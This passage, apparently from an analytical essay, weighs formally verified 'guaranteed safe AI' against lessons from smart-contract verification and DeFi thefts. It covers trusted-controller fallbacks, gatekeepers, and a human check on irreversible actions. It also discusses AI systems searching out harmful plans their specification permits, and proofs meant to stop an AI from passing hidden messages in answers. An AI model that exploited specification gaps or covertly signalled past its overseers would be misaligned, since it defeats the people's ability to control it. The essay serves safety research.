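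Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's response, makes a still narrower proposal, for a DNA synthesizer that would make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would cover the machine and its list but no biology. This largely answers Dickson's objection, but the board still has to decide what is harmful. Whoever opened a Uniswap pool had to make a similar decision about which tokens were safe, because the proof didn't cover it. A board at least has the expertise to make the decision and the authority to change it.

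Dickson's criticism therefore applies more to some proposals than to others. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesizers that could not make certain pathogens, a requirement that can be specified with a list of those pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also discussed bounding the risk that any given sequence has harmful uses, which requires a model of biology.

Cautious models can become too vague to be useful. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a verifier has to bound x − x. If it treats the two x's as unrelated, it gets a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. In a large model, such errors can accumulate until the verifier can't rule anything out. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's response, calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative models are feasible.

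This problem also arises in contract verification. Assuming that outside code can do anything is a sound overapproximation, but it causes false alarms. 2VYPER reduces them with constraints that it proves from the contract's code. Cautious models can therefore be made useful, with work. For the physical world, somebody would have to justify each constraint by experiment, and the constraint could still be wrong.

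Ammann also describes a design that needs less foresight. An advanced AI controller runs the system, and a simpler trusted controller stands by. The verifier only has to establish, about two steps ahead, that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. This suits a power grid better than a conversation, because engineers know what a safe state of a grid is. Ammann similarly says that the whole approach suits fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

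### What a partial guarantee is worth

Even a narrow proof can remove a whole class of errors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples such as proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, and accepts that verification can't eliminate every risk. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, note that 105 million fuzzing runs on the verified version of zlib found only two bugs, both outside the verified code. The contract cases are consistent with this, since no attacker in the thefts from Balancer to KelpDAO broke a property that a prover had established under true assumptions.

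Defenders can also point out that the missing properties, such as Balancer's share-value property, were easy to state. Stating properties can itself expose flaws. In *Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean*, Park specifies a simple vault (a contract that pools deposits), and verifying it reveals a well-known flaw in its design.

This counts in favour of verification, because Balancer and Dexter failed to check the right properties, and better methods can help with that. But hindsight makes those properties look easier to specify than they were. Even knowing how each attack worked, Bobadilla and colleagues could write effective guards against only about half of them. "The value of a share" also has a fairly clear meaning, whereas people might still disagree about which property an AI system had violated even after it had misled somebody.

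The alternative to a partial guarantee is often testing alone, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider insufficient. A short calculation illustrates why. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3 / n

Testers would need about three million successful tests to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million tasks. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which an attacker can prevent by choosing unusual inputs. A proof that an agent can't spend more than $500 covers those inputs too.

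Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find its flaws. The contract thefts support the claim that attackers find flaws. But they found one in Balancer even though it had proofs, so it is more useful to ask which properties of a system have been proved than whether it has a proof.

A partial guarantee could do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. In October 2025, two companies announced that they had teamed up to verify "all of the core" chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. After somebody found a bug, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar danger for AI agents. Software that translates instructions into formal rules usually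 gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof about the rules can give false assurance.

Dougherty (2025) sensibly points out in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* that a proof shows that the code meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, therefore treats verification as one layer of defence among several. A commenter on Ammann's response who works on guaranteed safe AI agrees, and concludes that the name is a misnomer because "guarantee" does not suggest a defence that leaves gaps.

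### Differences in both directions

Contracts are easier to specify than most AI systems, but they are not easier to protect in every way.

| | Smart contract | AI system acting in the world | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Can read the code, stay anonymous and collect money at once | Often have less access and no immediate reward | Contract |
| Repair | Often impossible after release | Operators can usually update the system or switch it off | Contract |
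| Search for gaps in the specification | By outsiders | By outsiders and perhaps by the system itself | AI system |
| Unsafe actions | The contract can reverse a whole transaction if a check fails | Many actions are final | AI system |
| Losses | Countable, and sometimes returned | May include deaths or a lasting loss of control | AI system |

The top two rows weaken the argument from contracts. A gap in a contract's specification can cost $100 million because thousands of capable people have a reason to look for it, while a similar gap in the specification for a warehouse robot's software might never matter. If AI developers write specifications as good as Balancer's, they may see fewer failures from outside attacks, at least while the rewards for attackers are smaller.

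That advantage may not last. Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* discusses research that tested AI agents on 405 contracts that people had exploited in practice. As agents improve at finding such flaws, attackers can use them to search systems that were not worth a person's time.

An AI system may also do the searching itself, with no thief involved. Suppose that one in a million of the plans its specification permits is harmful, and that the harmful plans happen to score best on the goal its developers set. If the system picked a permitted plan at random, it would do harm about once in a million tasks. If it generates n plans and picks the one with the highest score, the probability of harm on each task is

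1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is one in a million. With a million plans, this is 63%. With ten million, it is over 99.99%. This is the same formula that describes a fuzzer's chance of finding a rare bug, and here it works against the developers. Dougherty makes the general point that specifications of human values would not survive strong optimization.

The calculation matters more for broad specifications than for narrow ones. If a spending limit holds for every plan, no search can find a plan that exceeds it. Ammann proposes another narrow restriction, for AI systems that might pass hidden messages in their answers. The system would have to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then convey only one bit of its own choosing, by answering or declining to answer. But few everyday requests have exactly one correct answer.

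The possibility of recovery may matter most. Victims of several contract thefts got money back. Developers could also learn from each theft which property to specify next, though Balancer's loss came after years of thefts through rounding errors. That way of learning is unacceptable where a single failure could kill many people, so developers have to find any property missing from the specification beforehand.

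Schneier thinks smart contracts were a bad idea because "a human process is actually a security feature". A bank clerk can question a strange payment even if no rule forbids it. A commenter in the discussion *Are smart contracts AI complete* similarly favours contracts that release money only when all the parties and an arbitrator agree. An AI system's gatekeeper could include a person who can question irreversible actions. This would slow the system down but offer some protection against omissions in the specification.

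### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on a good deal. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile for powerful AI systems. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety, and agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that large neural networks are too complicated to reason about directly. Dougherty regards the best attempt at proving things about them as a negative result. Even for toy networks, each doubling of the network's width made a proof take nearly eight times as much work.

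Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether AI will help with models and specifications as much as it helps with proofs. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would improve theorem proving, but expected major help with models and specifications to come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences of it, while people kept the models readable and checked them. AI has since become much better at writing proofs. The evidence that it can help with modelling is weaker, since the models it writes have often failed to match the real code.

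*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) itself lists how to be sure that a specification is complete as a research project. A commenter on the post recalls that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler concepts. A direct test would be to give teams the code and specifications of systems whose flaws are not yet public, and count how often they add the missing property with and without AI. Category Labs' experiment with four bugs was a small step toward such a test.

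People also disagree about whether narrow guarantees would prevent enough of the harm. Ammann thinks that securing critical software would reduce the damage that rogue people or AI systems could do, and that proofs could help rivals verify each other's promises. Hatfield-Dodds regards better software security as valuable but not really an AI safety agenda. Others reply that any safety plan could fail if somebody steals the model. Incident records could help settle this if analysts sorted AI failures as they sort DeFi losses, by whether a narrow property would have prevented them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a discouraging result from a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

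A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within the proposed restrictions. If that fraction is small, developers will be tempted to run their systems without the restrictions. Trials could measure how much useful work a gatekeeper prevents by comparing the same AI system with and without one.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can prove something informative about a physical object that an adversary is trying to defeat. Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter called this unfair to a proposal less than a year old. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested a suitable test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt this demonstration or that it would fail, and someone who co-wrote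 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted.

Under the terms they discussed, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working locks. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Another participant pointed out that defining "pick" would be much of the work, because any definition would probably have gaps. A lock that survived would be evidence that proofs can extend to physical objects, though a lock is far simpler than a cell. If nobody builds one, Hatfield-Dodds will win the money, but that result would be little evidence about whether such a proof is possible.
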